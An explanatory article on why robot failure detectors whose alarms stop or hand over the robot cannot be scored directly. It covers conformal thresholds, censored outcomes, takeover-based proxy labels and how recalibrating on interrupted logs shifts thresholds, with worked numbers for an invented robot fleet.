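# Judging and recalibrating a robot failure detector when its alarms stop the robot

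## Why an alarm that stops the robot leaves its own accuracy unknown

A robot failure detector is a program that watches a robot work and raises an alarm when the task looks likely to fail. Its users want to know how many failures it catches and how many good attempts it flags by mistake. If the alarm only notified them, they could let every attempt finish and count both. Usually the alarm also interrupts the robot, so they cannot see whether the attempt would have failed.

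Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block and put it in a tray. The gripper closes loosely on one corner of the block, the detector raises an alarm, and the arm stops. An operator then removes the block and resets the scene, so nobody learns whether the block would have fallen. If it would have, the alarm saved some time and perhaps prevented a broken part. If the grip would have held, the alarm ended a good attempt, but the log entry would be the same.

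*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same situation in a simulator. A loose grasp drops the block where the arm can hardly reach it. If the robot continues, it keeps retrying until time runs out, while a reset from the same moment finishes the task sooner. The researchers can observe both outcomes because a simulator can restore that moment and run it twice, whereas on a real workbench they would see only one.

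A learned policy controls the robot arm. This policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and the arm's position and outputs the next movements. Developers typically train it on recordings of people doing the task. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start until it succeeds, fails or is interrupted. During a rollout, the detector repeatedly computes a score that is higher when failure looks more likely, and it raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

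*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such score, called STAC. The robot's policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC measures how much these plans differ on the steps they share and sums the differences over the rollout. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon gets a high score.

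### Setting the threshold from successes

Failures are hard to use for choosing the threshold because they are scarce before deployment and the next one may not resemble any earlier one. Many recent detectors use only successes, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents not needing failure data as a feature of the approach.

The threshold is set using n successful rollouts of the policy on tasks it handles well. Each rollout contributes the highest score it reached at any moment. For a tolerable false-alarm rate a, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − a)) and "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. A new success from the same distribution then triggers an alarm with probability at most a.

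If the new success's highest score is ranked with the other n, it is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, because all the rollouts come from the same source. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks above k, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks, at most a share a of the total. Using each rollout's highest score also accounts for the detector checking its score many times, because if the highest score stays below the threshold, so do all the others. Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the version that uses the rollout's highest score as simple but conservative.

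Rounding matters when there are few rollouts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successes per task at a = 5%. Here k = ceil(20 × 0.95) = 19, so the threshold is the highest score seen in any of the 19. With 18 successes, k would still be 19, which is more than the number of scores, so no finite threshold could guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Agia and colleagues had only ten successes for their test on a real robot pushing a chair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. With ten successes, the lowest false alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

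The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets. A threshold set at the highest of 19 scores has a 38% chance (0.95 to the 19th power, assuming no ties) of giving a false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of giving one above 10%. Some detectors also leave out the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile, so it calls its error level approximate. The difference is usually small. With fifty successes and a = 5%, the uncorrected rule picks the 48th smallest score instead of the 49th, and the bound becomes 3 in 51, or 5.9%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its threshold at the 90% quantile of the same rollout maxima.

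The requirement that rollouts come from the same distribution is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Agia and colleagues tried to save effort by calibrating on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own successes, but false alarms rose significantly because the policy reached situations that were absent from the demonstrations. They also removed by hand the successes where the robot jittered or damaged the box, so the guarantee covers clean successes and not every rollout that completes the task. New objects or a worn gripper can break the condition after deployment, and recalibrating on a log full of interrupted rollouts can move the threshold in the wrong direction.

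Even where the condition holds, the procedure doesn't measure the detection rate, because the calculation includes no failures. The detection rate is the share of rollouts that set off the alarm, out of those that would fail if left alone. A detector that assigned scores at random would pass this calibration as well as any other, and at a = 5% it would catch about one failure in twenty.

STAC's results show that a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most failures. On a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the policy fails by behaving erratically, and STAC caught 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 6%. On another task, the robots had to cover an object, and the policy tended to fail by calmly and confidently putting the cover in the wrong place. STAC caught 12% of those failures, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Anyone who looked only at false alarms would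 have thought it equally good at both tasks. Agia and colleagues expected this weakness and paired STAC with a vision-language model that watches the video. Together they caught 88% of failures on the covering task, with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

### The outcome if left alone

Those percentages could be calculated because every test rollout ran to its end. Agia and colleagues first recorded the rollouts and labelled each a success or a failure by its final state, then ran the detector over the recordings to see when it would have raised an alarm. In use, their design stops the robot at the first warning. *EqC* (2026), which describes a detector meant to call for human takeover, labels a successful rollout as needing no intervention and a failed one as needing it. A rollout that an alarm cut short has no final result, so it has no label.

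Once an alarm triggers an intervention, we can't observe the outcome if left alone, meaning whether the rollout would have succeeded or failed had nobody intervened. An intervention is anything the alarm triggers that changes the rollout, whether a stop, a reset, a scripted recovery or a human takeover. Statisticians call the outcome if left alone a potential outcome and write it Y(0), with Y(1) for the outcome under intervention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out the notation for decisions about people, and it applies unchanged to robots. Each case has a potential outcome for every possible decision, but the record shows only the outcome of the decision taken.

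Let Y(0) = 1 denote failure. A true alarm is an alarm on a rollout with Y(0) = 1, and a false alarm is an alarm on a rollout with Y(0) = 0. The false-alarm rate is the share of rollouts with Y(0) = 0 on which the detector alarms. If a rollout finishes without an alarm or intervention, the log contains Y(0), so missed failures (rollouts that failed without an alarm) can be counted. If an intervention cuts the rollout short, Y(0) is lost. This loss, called intervention censoring, affects the rollouts needed to determine whether the alarms were right. The remaining data can still bound some of the accuracy figures, though the bounds are often wide.

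Y(0), whether a stopped rollout would have failed if allowed to continue, is defined only for a given time limit. A robot that drops a block within reach may pick it up on the fourth try if it has enough time. In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failure is a rollout that did not finish within 220 steps, and some might have succeeded with a longer limit.

A policy with random behaviour adds a further difficulty. The policy that Agia and colleagues monitor draws its movements from a probability distribution, so two continuations from the same loose grip can end differently. Y(0) is then a probability at the moment of the alarm rather than a fixed fact. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues likewise define success after an alarm as the chance of finishing within the remaining steps, given the state, the policy and the action taken. They estimate it by restoring a saved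 moment and running it forward, four times at first and sixteen times where the answer is close.

In one experimental condition, 66 rollouts failed. In 14 of these, there was a moment from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success, by a deliberately cautious estimate. An alarm at that moment would have been followed by failure in the original recording but by success in perhaps half of the reruns. Some of this variation comes from a little noise that the experiment added to the arm's commands, but a physical arm also has noise.

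Accuracy rates are still meaningful. If ten alarms each come at a moment when failure has a 70% chance, the expected number of true alarms is seven, although nobody can say which alarms are true. But a single replay that continues past the alarm and succeeds doesn't prove that the alarm was a mistake.

### What a stop, a takeover and a call for attention hide

How much the log loses depends on what the alarm sets off.

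When an alarm triggers a hard stop, we never learn whether that rollout would have succeeded. The robot may be reset and try again, but the second attempt is a new rollout, so its success doesn't show whether the first would have succeeded. Collecting more stopped rollouts doesn't help determine which alarms were right.

When a person takes over, the log does record an ending, but this makes it easier to misread because the ending is Y(1), the person's result. If a skilled operator rescues every flagged rollout, the log shows successes whether all the alarms were true or all were false. A scripted recovery causes the same problem, because the log then records the script's result. In 14 of the 66 failures above, there was a moment when the robot had at least a 50% chance of success if it carried on. The number was 33 when the robot followed a fixed routine of freezing, releasing and backing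 off before the policy resumed.

An intervention can also turn a success into a failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) compares a robot policy from Xiaomi working alone with the same policy under a supervisor called Astra, which can give it instructions or take over. Eleven tasks that the policy had completed alone failed under supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in all eleven. In three of them, its corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then held the gripper shut, which prevented a second try. Someone who read only the log of supervised runs would see eleven failures and might count any alarm before them as correct. Each standalone success is a single run of a partly random system, so a few of the eleven might have failed on a repeat anyway, but the supervisor caused the gripper to stay shut.

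An alarm that calls for a person's attention leaves the robot running while the person comes to look. If the person lets it continue, the rollout finishes and shows whether the alarm was correct. If the person steps in, the outcome without intervention is lost, as before. This arrangement hides the fewest outcomes, but people step in when things look bad, so the outcomes that remain visible come mostly from the alarms that looked least serious and don't represent the rest well.

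Alarms and interventions don't always coincide. In *Body and Soul*, the policy failed in 48 scenes both with and without the supervisor. An alert for stalled progress went off in 35 of them, but the supervisor intervened in 46, because a dropped object or an unsafe motion could trigger an intervention without an alert. An intervention can therefore hide how a rollout would have ended even when no alarm went off. Identifying these rollouts requires a log that records both alarms and interventions.

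### The same gap in other fields

The same problem arises in courts, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back for the hearing. Researchers call this a problem of selective labels (*The Selective Labels Problem*) because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. Methods exist for filling in the detained defendants' outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that they all rest on assumptions nobody can verify.

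When a card issuer blocks a payment as suspected fraud, the payment never goes through, so the issuer can't learn from its outcome whether it was honest. Liu and colleagues give the similar example of banks, which never see whether the loans they refuse would have been repaid.

Hospital risk alerts are the closest parallel to a robot alarm that calls for an operator's attention. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "confounding medical interventions" for cases where a program flags a patient as high-risk, a clinician treats the patient, and the treatment changes the outcome that the program had predicted. Because the clinician decides whether to treat after seeing the alert, Y(0), the patient's outcome under standard care, is unobserved only for treated patients. In one sepsis warning system that the paper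 discusses, clinicians' readiness to respond to an alert depended on their earlier experience with the system. A robot operator who has responded to five false alarms may likewise ignore the next alarm, which changes the share of flagged rollouts with a visible outcome even though the detector stays the same.

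## What the deployment log can show, and what filling its gaps does to the figures

In an invented example, a company runs a fleet of robot arms and logs 2,000 rollouts in a month. The detector raises an alarm on 155 rollouts, and each alarm stops the arm. The other 1,845 rollouts run to completion, and 1,805 of them succeed while 40 fail.

The company has to judge the detector without knowing how the 155 stopped rollouts would have ended, but an invented example can include those outcomes. Here, 60 would have failed if left alone and 95 would have succeeded. The detector missed another 40 failures, so it caught 60 of 100, a detection rate of 60%. It also stopped 95 of the 1,900 rollouts that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its alarm precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 60 in 155, or 38.7%.

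### What the log settles and what it only bounds

The company knows that 40 of the 1,845 unflagged rollouts failed, or 2.2%. This rate is useful to whoever cleans up after failures, but it is easy to mistake for the share of failures that the detector misses. The detector misses 40 of all 100 failures, or 40%, and calculating that share requires knowing how many of the stopped rollouts would have failed.

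Even the count of 40 depends on correct labels, and a robot's own success check can be wrong. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) disturbed the objects in two simulated tasks and checked for success using only the arms' own sensor readings. Of the episodes that passed this simple check, 47.6% in one task and 31.8% in the other had failed.

If we accept the labels, only one number is missing. Let T be the number of true alarms, which can be anything from 0 to 155. The accuracy figures all follow from it:

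- precision = T / 155
- detection rate = T / (T + 40)
- false-alarm rate = (155 − T) / (1,960 − T)
- failure prevalence = (T + 40) / 2,000

Failure prevalence is the share of all rollouts that would fail if none were stopped. The 1,960 in the false-alarm rate is the 1,805 observed successes plus all 155 stopped rollouts. Subtracting T removes the stopped rollouts that would have failed.

| True alarms (T) | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failure prevalence |
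|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 2% |
| 30 | 19.4% | 42.9% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| 60 (the hidden truth) | 38.7% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 71.4% | 3% | 7% |
| 155 | 100% | 79.5% | 0% | 9.75% |

Precision can't be determined from the log and could be anything from 0 to 100%. The false-alarm rate is at most 7.9%, because even if every alarm were false, the detector would have stopped only 155 of 1,960 good rollouts. That may be reassuring enough for a company that mainly worries about losing good attempts. The detection rate has no useful lower limit, but with 40 missed failures it can't exceed 79.5%. If the detector's supplier advertises 90%, the detector fell short of that on these rollouts.

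The four figures also change together, because true and false alarms must add up to 155, so a reader can check whether reported figures are consistent. Suppose a report on this fleet gives a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detection rate of 75% requires 120 true alarms, which leaves 35 false ones and a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires 60 true alarms. No value of T gives both rates, so at least one must come from different rollouts or from a mistake.

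The log doesn't even prove that the detector is better than chance. Stopping 155 rollouts at random would catch about 7.75% of the failures. The detector beats that if at least four of its alarms are true, but not if only three are. Hardly anyone would expect a serious detector to be right only three times in 155, but that expectation rests on earlier tests, because the log would look the same whether three alarms were true or many more. Ten months of data in the same proportions would leave all the bounds unchanged.

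### Borrowing the false-alarm rate from calibration

The company set the threshold using successful rollouts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If that rate still holds in the field, it limits how many of the 155 alarms can be false.

Let F be the number of false alarms. The rollouts that would succeed if left alone are the 1,805 that did succeed plus these F, so the assumed false-alarm rate of at most 5% means F ≤ 0.05 × (1,805 + F), which gives F ≤ 95. At least 60 alarms are then true, so the detection rate is at least 60%, precision is at least 38.7%, and failure prevalence is at least 5%. For any other log with S unflagged successes and a tolerated false-alarm rate a, at most S × a / (1 − a) alarms can be false.

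The calibration provides this information even though it used no failures. The upper limits do not change, because the real false-alarm rate could be well below 5%. The hidden true values equal the lower limits only because the example sets the fleet's false-alarm rate at exactly 5%.

The lower limit on detection is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. At 6%, as many as 115 alarms could be false, and the limit drops from 60% to 50%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one threshold for 5% false alarms but measured 7.25% on held-out simulated rollouts. At that rate, the fleet's limit would be only 26%. Above 7.9%, all 155 alarms could be false, and the calibration adds nothing.

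The number of false alarms also varies by chance. If each good rollout has exactly a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the fleet would average about 95 false alarms a month, with a standard deviation of about ten. A month with 105 would be unremarkable, and the detection rate for that month would be 56%.

New objects and worn grippers can push the false-alarm rate above 5% after deployment, and so can successes that are messier than the ones used for calibration. A robot that misses a grasp, tries again and finishes the job has succeeded, but a detector may well give the missed grasp a high score. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) train a detector to do this on a robot that assembles sandwiches, labelling a missed grasp as a mistake even when the robot recovers. If such a detector meets more retries in the field than it did during calibration, its false-alarm rate will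 rise even though the detector itself hasn't changed. Companies also retrain their policies, and a threshold calibrated on the old policy's successes doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate on the new policy's.

The company can't detect any of these problems from the log. All the alarms in it could be true, however many there are, so the company can't use it to disprove a claimed false-alarm rate of 5%. If the number of alarms doubled next month, the company couldn't tell from the increase alone whether the robots were failing more often or the detector was flagging more good rollouts.

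The company could also estimate T from a trial run without the detector. Suppose it had watched 200 rollouts run to the end before it switched the alarms on, and 10 of them failed. A 5% failure rate implies 100 failures in 2,000 rollouts. Subtracting the 40 missed failures leaves 60 true alarms, which happens to be correct. But with 10 failures in 200, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 2.4% to 9%, or 48 to 180 failures in the fleet. The number of true alarms could then be anything from 8 to 140, and the detection rate from 17% to 78%. The estimate also assumes that the work and the policy haven't changed since the trial.

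### Ways of filling in the missing outcomes

A precision known only to lie between 0 and 100% is awkward to report, so evaluators may give the stopped rollouts a label and calculate precision as usual. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on tools that support decisions in fields such as medicine and child welfare, calls such a label a proxy because it is available in the data and stands in for the outcome that people care about.

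The table applies four common treatments to the invented fleet. The row for the final result assumes a person takes over after each of the 155 alarms and finishes the task 140 times. The row for the operator's decision assumes a person checks the robot after each alarm, steps in on 110 rollouts (all 60 that would have failed and 50 that would have succeeded), and lets the other 45 continue to success.

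| Treatment of flagged rollouts | Alarms counted as true | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth | 60 | 38.7% | 60% | 5% |
| Leave them out | none left to count | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Count every alarm as a failure | 155 | 100% | 79.5% | 0% |
| Use the final result after takeover | 15 | 9.7% | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| Use the operator's decision to step in | 110 | 71% | 73.3% | 2.4% |

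The detector is the same in every row. Every treatment except leaving the rollouts out amounts to choosing a value for T, and all the chosen values are consistent with the log. One analyst could report a precision of 100% and another 9.7%, and nothing in the data would show who was wrong.

**Leaving the stopped rollouts out** removes every alarm, leaving none to score. Other results drawn from the remaining 1,845 rollouts will be biased too. The policy appears to succeed 97.8% of the time, but it would succeed 95% of the time if the detector never stopped it.

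The completed rollouts are also a poor test for a new detector. Suppose a replacement would catch 50 of the 60 failures that the old detector caught, and 10 of the 40 that it missed. Its detection rate is 60%, the same as the old one's. If the company replays only the completed rollouts, the replacement catches 10 of 40 failures, and its detection rate appears to be 25%. These rollouts include only failures that the old detector missed, so testing on them underestimates any detector that tends to catch the same failures as the old one.

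*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that explores tunnels and can ask a remote operator for help. The operator responds by giving it a point on the map to drive to. One part of the system estimates how much progress the robot would make by itself. Its training data leaves out the periods when the robot is following an operator's directions, since progress made then isn't the robot's own. That is reasonable, but those periods began when somebody thought the robot needed help, and it might have made little progress in them on its own. Leaving them out therefore probably makes the estimates somewhat optimistic.

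**Counting every alarm as a failure** makes every alarm correct by definition. This can happen unintentionally, for instance if a dashboard totals alarms under the heading "failures prevented". Such a dashboard would show 155 prevented failures for the fleet, although the detector prevented at most 60.

A detector also scores better under this treatment when it raises more alarms. If the company lowered the threshold until 600 rollouts set off an alarm and 20 failures did not, precision would still be 100% and the detection rate would appear to rise to 96.8%. But only 100 rollouts would fail if left alone. Since 20 of those set off no alarm, 80 of the alarms would be true and 520 false.

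**Using the final result after a takeover** usually errs in the other direction, because the alarm is counted as false whenever a person rescues a rollout that was about to fail. Guerdan and colleagues would call this an intervention effect.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide data on how often people rescue such rollouts. They ran one policy on ten families of simulated tasks and collected rollouts that hadn't finished after one and a half times the average length of a human demonstration. An annotator marked the short interval in which each failure began. The simulator can restore the exact state of the robot and its surroundings, so an operator then took over from ten randomly chosen moments within that interval. Every one of these rollouts had failed when the robot carried on alone, but the operator completed the task in 88.8% of attempts, and the rate stayed between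 86% and 91% across five levels of difficulty.

If a detector had raised its alarm at those moments, almost nine in ten of its true alarms would have looked false. At that rate, operators would rescue the task after about 53 of the fleet's 60 true alarms. The percentage may not apply to physical robots, because one person performed all the takeovers and the researchers had removed near misses from the set of failures. But whatever the percentage, better operators make the detector look worse, and with perfect operators its measured precision and detection rate would both be zero. In the invented fleet, the figures are correct only if the operators happen to fail at exactly 60 of the 155 tasks.

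Jiang and colleagues train their robot to ask for help by scoring each request on what happens afterward, whether or not an operator responds. If the operator responds and the robot then explores new ground, the request earns between 6 and 11 points. If nobody responds, the request earns one point when the robot stays stuck and loses one when it makes progress. The score therefore reflects how the robot does on its own only when a request goes unanswered. If the operator's directions arrive just before the robot would have freed itself, the request can still earn the higher score. This suits their aim of learning when help is useful, but the scores are not a record of which requests came before real failures.

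### The operator's decision as the label

The remaining treatment labels a rollout as a failure if the operator chose to step in. In the invented fleet, this gives a precision of 71%, almost twice the true figure, because the operator stepped in on 50 rollouts that would have succeeded. The treatment sounds more reasonable than the others because it relies on the judgment of someone watching the robot.

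The 45 flagged rollouts that the operator let continue all succeeded, so at most 110 alarms can be true. Using the operator's decision as the label sets T to 110, the highest possible value, because it counts every interrupted rollout as a failure. A more cautious operator who stepped in 150 times would raise the apparent precision to 97% without any change to the robot or the detector.

Robotics researchers have used this label for several years, mainly because it is easy to collect and doesn't require letting robots fail. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), Liu, Dass and colleagues had an operator watch every rollout in the first round. They labelled the moments just before each takeover as failures and trained a detector on them. In later rounds, the detector called the operator when it predicted a failure or an unfamiliar situation.

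To test the detector, a person supervised rollouts from start to finish and marked time steps. The score is the number of steps that both the person and the detector marked, divided by the number that either marked, so perfect agreement gives 1. The detector scored between 0.205 and 0.317 on four tasks, two of them on a physical arm, while three earlier methods scored between 0.044 and 0.197. For comparison, two stretches of equal length that share 46% of their steps would score 0.3.

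These scores show that the new detector was better than the earlier methods at predicting when a person would step in. They are weaker evidence that it was better at predicting failure, because the test used takeovers as the correct answer, and the new detector had learned from takeovers while the earlier methods relied on other signals. Each task also had only one operator, so the detector may have learned that person's habits.

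Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to many tasks with Sirius-Fleet, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. They again labelled the stretch before each takeover as a failure, and measured how much the detector's predictions overlapped with the operator's interventions. On five simulated tasks, the overlap ranged from 45.0% for turning off a tap to 99.4% for setting up a coffee mug. They also tied one of the alarm thresholds to how often people intervened, so the label also influenced later alarms.

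In both systems, people watched everything in the first round but afterwards stepped in only when the detector raised an alarm. A later rollout that failed without an alarm would therefore contain no takeover and supply no failure label. If the invented company used takeovers as its only failure labels, its 40 missed failures would disappear and its detection rate would be 110 out of 110, or 100%. The table gives 110 out of 150, or 73.3%, because it includes the 40 missed failures, which the log recorded.

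Liu, Dass and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and colleagues also reported how often the robot and operator succeeded together. Sirius-Fleet exceeded 95% in simulation and on physical arms. The invented fleet would reach 97.25%, counting the 1,805 successes by robots and the 140 by people. This combined success rate is a good measure of how much work gets done. Missed failures lower it, but false alarms hardly affect it as long as people finish the tasks they take over. Both groups therefore also reported a score that falls as people intervene more. That score measures how much human effort the system uses, but it doesn't separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones.

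Sa and colleagues at Chef Robotics applied the idea in 2026 to their physical sandwich station, which already records when an operator is in control. Because people react late, the researchers started the mistake label 1.5 seconds before each takeover. They left the few seconds before that out of training because it is unclear how to label them. They had 134 rollouts with 333 takeovers and kept 24 rollouts for testing. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A detector trained only on hand-marked mistakes scored 0.38, and adding the takeover labels raised this to 0.82. The share of takeovers that came after a sustained alert rose from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time rose from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

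The test labels also came from takeovers, so Sa and colleagues say the result measures agreement with where the operator intervened, not with an independent definition of failure. They make an exception for the warning time because it uses the recorded start of the takeover and doesn't depend on how they built the labels. The detector did alert before the operator acted, but an alert before an unnecessary takeover is still a false alarm, and the warning time doesn't show which takeovers were necessary. Some of the rise from 0.38 to 0.82 may also come from learning what makes these operators step in.

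They compared the detectors at a false-positive rate of 5% per frame, whereas the 5% in the invented fleet is per rollout. Their model scores two frames a second and a typical sandwich takes 73 seconds, so 5% is about seven frames per sandwich. If those frames were spread evenly, nearly every good rollout would contain a false alert.

An imagined operator's decision can also serve as a label. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a Gemini model to mark when each failure began in videos of failed rollouts. If no single mistake stands out, for instance because the robot is stuck, the model marks the moment when a human operator would take over. This is less of a problem than using a real takeover as a label, because the rollout had already run to its end and failed, so the imagined takeover affects only the recorded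 time of the failure.

How much takeovers differ from failures depends on why people step in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. To test whether people react to a bad movement, the researchers compared the quality of the robot's chosen action when people intervened and when they didn't, using a separately trained policy as the reference. They found almost no difference. People tended instead to step in after the estimated chance of success had stopped rising or started to fall.

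A robot that has stopped making progress may well be about to fail, but it may also be about to try again and succeed. The study can't show how often each happens, because here too, once an operator takes over, no one can see what the robot would have done on its own. It was also a small pilot with robots that were still learning, and operators of a finished product may be more patient. Even so, it gives reason to expect two errors when a detector is judged by takeovers: the detector would get credit for flagging slow rollouts that would eventually have succeeded, and would lose credit for flagging a fast-moving robot that is doing the wrong thing without hesitating, if the operator doesn't notice in time.

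Operators also step in at different stages. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a method for training robots during supervised work in which the operator can correct the robot before it fails or rescue it afterwards. An early correction may interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded, while a rescue starts after the robot has failed. A log that records only that somebody took over doesn't distinguish the two. If it also recorded the operator's reason, analysts could separate them, but for early corrections they would still be relying on the operator's opinion of whether the robot would have failed.

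People's expectations of the robot probably also affect when they step in. In a user study for *MILE* (2025), a method that learns from interventions by modelling when and how people make them, each participant first watched three rollouts to learn what the robot could do. Someone who has just seen the robot recover from a bad grasp might wait longer before stepping in than someone who has seen it drop things, so the same rollout could get a different label depending on what the person had seen before.

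No published study appears to have measured how large these errors are on robots in regular use. Such a study would have to let some flagged rollouts continue and compare the resulting accuracy with the figures from takeovers or other substitute labels. The clearest numbers so far, including the 88.8% rescue rate from Li and colleagues, come from simulators. Sa and colleagues identify the problem with takeover labels on physical robots but don't estimate its size.

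## How recalibrating on interrupted data moves the threshold

A biased accuracy figure misleads its readers. If the company also uses the log to reset the detector's threshold, the bias changes which rollouts the detector stops next month, and those stops affect what the next log records.

Besides new objects and worn grippers, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) names operator behaviour and sensor drift as changes that can undermine the original calibration. Recalibrating on recent successes would correct for these changes if those successes represented all the rollouts that would succeed without interruption, but alarms that stop the robot end some of those rollouts before they can succeed.

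### Why the threshold falls

No published study appears to have tracked this drift on working robots, so what follows is a derivation. It assumes that the distribution of scores for good rollouts doesn't change from month to month, that every alarm stops the robot, and that the company calibrates on many correctly labelled successes.

The company sets its first threshold using rollouts that all ran to the end, choosing the score that 95% of successful rollouts stay below. When the alarms go live, the detector stops the other 5%, so the log's successes all come from the lower 95%. A month later, the company recalibrates on these successes and again picks the score that 95% of them stay below. Only 90.25% (95% of 95%) of the rollouts that would succeed if uninterrupted score below this new threshold, so it flags 9.75% of them while the company believes it flags 5%.

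In the invented fleet, 1,805 unflagged rollouts succeeded. Recalibrating lowers the threshold until the detector would have flagged five per cent of them, or about 90. The detector was already stopping 95 good rollouts, so it now stops about 185 of the 1,900 good ones.

When each further calibration uses only successes logged since the last one, it keeps 95% of the successful rollouts that the previous threshold let finish. After k calibrations, the true false-alarm rate is therefore 1 − 0.95^k. The table also gives the rate when half of every calibration pool comes from the original, uninterrupted rollouts.

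| Calibration | False-alarm rate, new successes only | Good rollouts stopped, of 1,900 | False-alarm rate, half original successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 185 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 271 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 352 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 430 | 9.6% |

By the fourteenth calibration on new successes only, the detector would stop just over half of all good rollouts. The lower threshold would also catch more failures, so a company that tracks only missed failures would see an improvement.

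For the half-and-half pool, let F be the share of good rollouts that score below the new threshold. The share below it is F in the original half and F / 0.95 in the recent half, which lacks the top 5%. The two shares must average 0.95, so F = 0.926 and the false-alarm rate is 7.4%. The rate then rises more slowly and never passes 10%. At 10%, no recent success lies above the threshold, so the 5% of the pool above it comes entirely from the original half, where it makes up 10%. This limit holds only while the original rollouts resemble the current work, which the company doubted when it decided to recalibrate.

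A threshold set from a small pool drifts in the same way. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses the highest score among 19 successes as its threshold. If a company copied this rule and later recalibrated on 19 new successes from its own log, all 19 would score below the old threshold, so the new threshold would be lower however much the work had changed. On average, one good rollout in twenty scores above the highest of 19, so the average false-alarm rate follows the same formula.

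Stopping breaks the guarantee's condition that calibration rollouts and new rollouts come from the same distribution. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies over the course of a rollout and relies on a similar condition. Stopping breaks that condition too, because the log is missing every success that crossed the threshold at any moment. In the same paper, successful rollouts had similar score profiles on tasks the detector had seen in training and tasks it hadn't, so the derivation's assumption of stable scores may be realistic for some detectors.

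If operators let some flagged rollouts continue, the threshold drifts more slowly. In the version of the fleet where 45 flagged rollouts continued and succeeded, the pool contains 1,850 successes, including those 45 above the old threshold. The company needs about 92 above the new threshold, so it lowers the threshold past only 47 more, and the false-alarm rate rises to 7.5% instead of 9.75%.

### Why the threshold can also rise

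Now suppose a person takes over after every alarm, and the log records a success whenever the task gets done. In the fleet, people finished 140 of the 155 flagged tasks, so the pool grows to 1,945 successes, of which 140 are above the threshold. That is 7.2%, and the company wants 5%, so it raises the threshold until about 97 remain above it.

The new threshold keeps about 69% of the alarms. If true and false alarms have similar scores, it keeps about 69% of each, so the detection rate falls from 60% to about 42% and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.5%. The drop in detection depends on how well the scores separate true alarms from false ones. If every true alarm scored higher than every false one, this threshold would remove only false alarms, and the detector would still catch 60% of failures.

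Unlike the downward drift, this drift nearly stops after a single step. The rollouts that people finish stay in the pool with their high scores, so about 5% of the pool is above the threshold at the next calibration, and the threshold stays where it is. But the rule now fixes the number of alarms regardless of how often the robot fails, so the detector becomes less sensitive when the robot gets worse. If the failure rate doubled to 10%, the pool would contain about 190 rescued rollouts above the original threshold, and the company would raise the threshold until only 95 remained above it. The detection rate would then be about 30%.

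When the calibration set is small, a few rescued rollouts can move the threshold a lot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) calibrates on 20 successful rollouts at a 5% error level and reports that one outlier can raise the threshold so far that some methods miss many failures on some tasks. Those outliers were rollouts in which the robot succeeded on its own, but including one rollout that a person saved from failure would have the same effect.

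The direction of the drift thus depends on how the software handles interrupted rollouts. The threshold falls if the software discards them and probably rises if it stores them under the final result.

### Retraining a classifier on its own alarms

Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of both success and failure, and a company may retrain the classifier as well as reset its threshold. If the company labels every alarm a failure, the new classifier learns to repeat the old one's decisions.

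Suppose 40% of loose grips on the block would fail if left alone, and the detector stops the robot at every loose grip. They all then appear in the log as failures. The retrained classifier scores loose grips higher, and slightly firmer grips, which look similar, may now cross the threshold too. If they do, the detector stops the robot at those as well, and they appear in the next log as failures.

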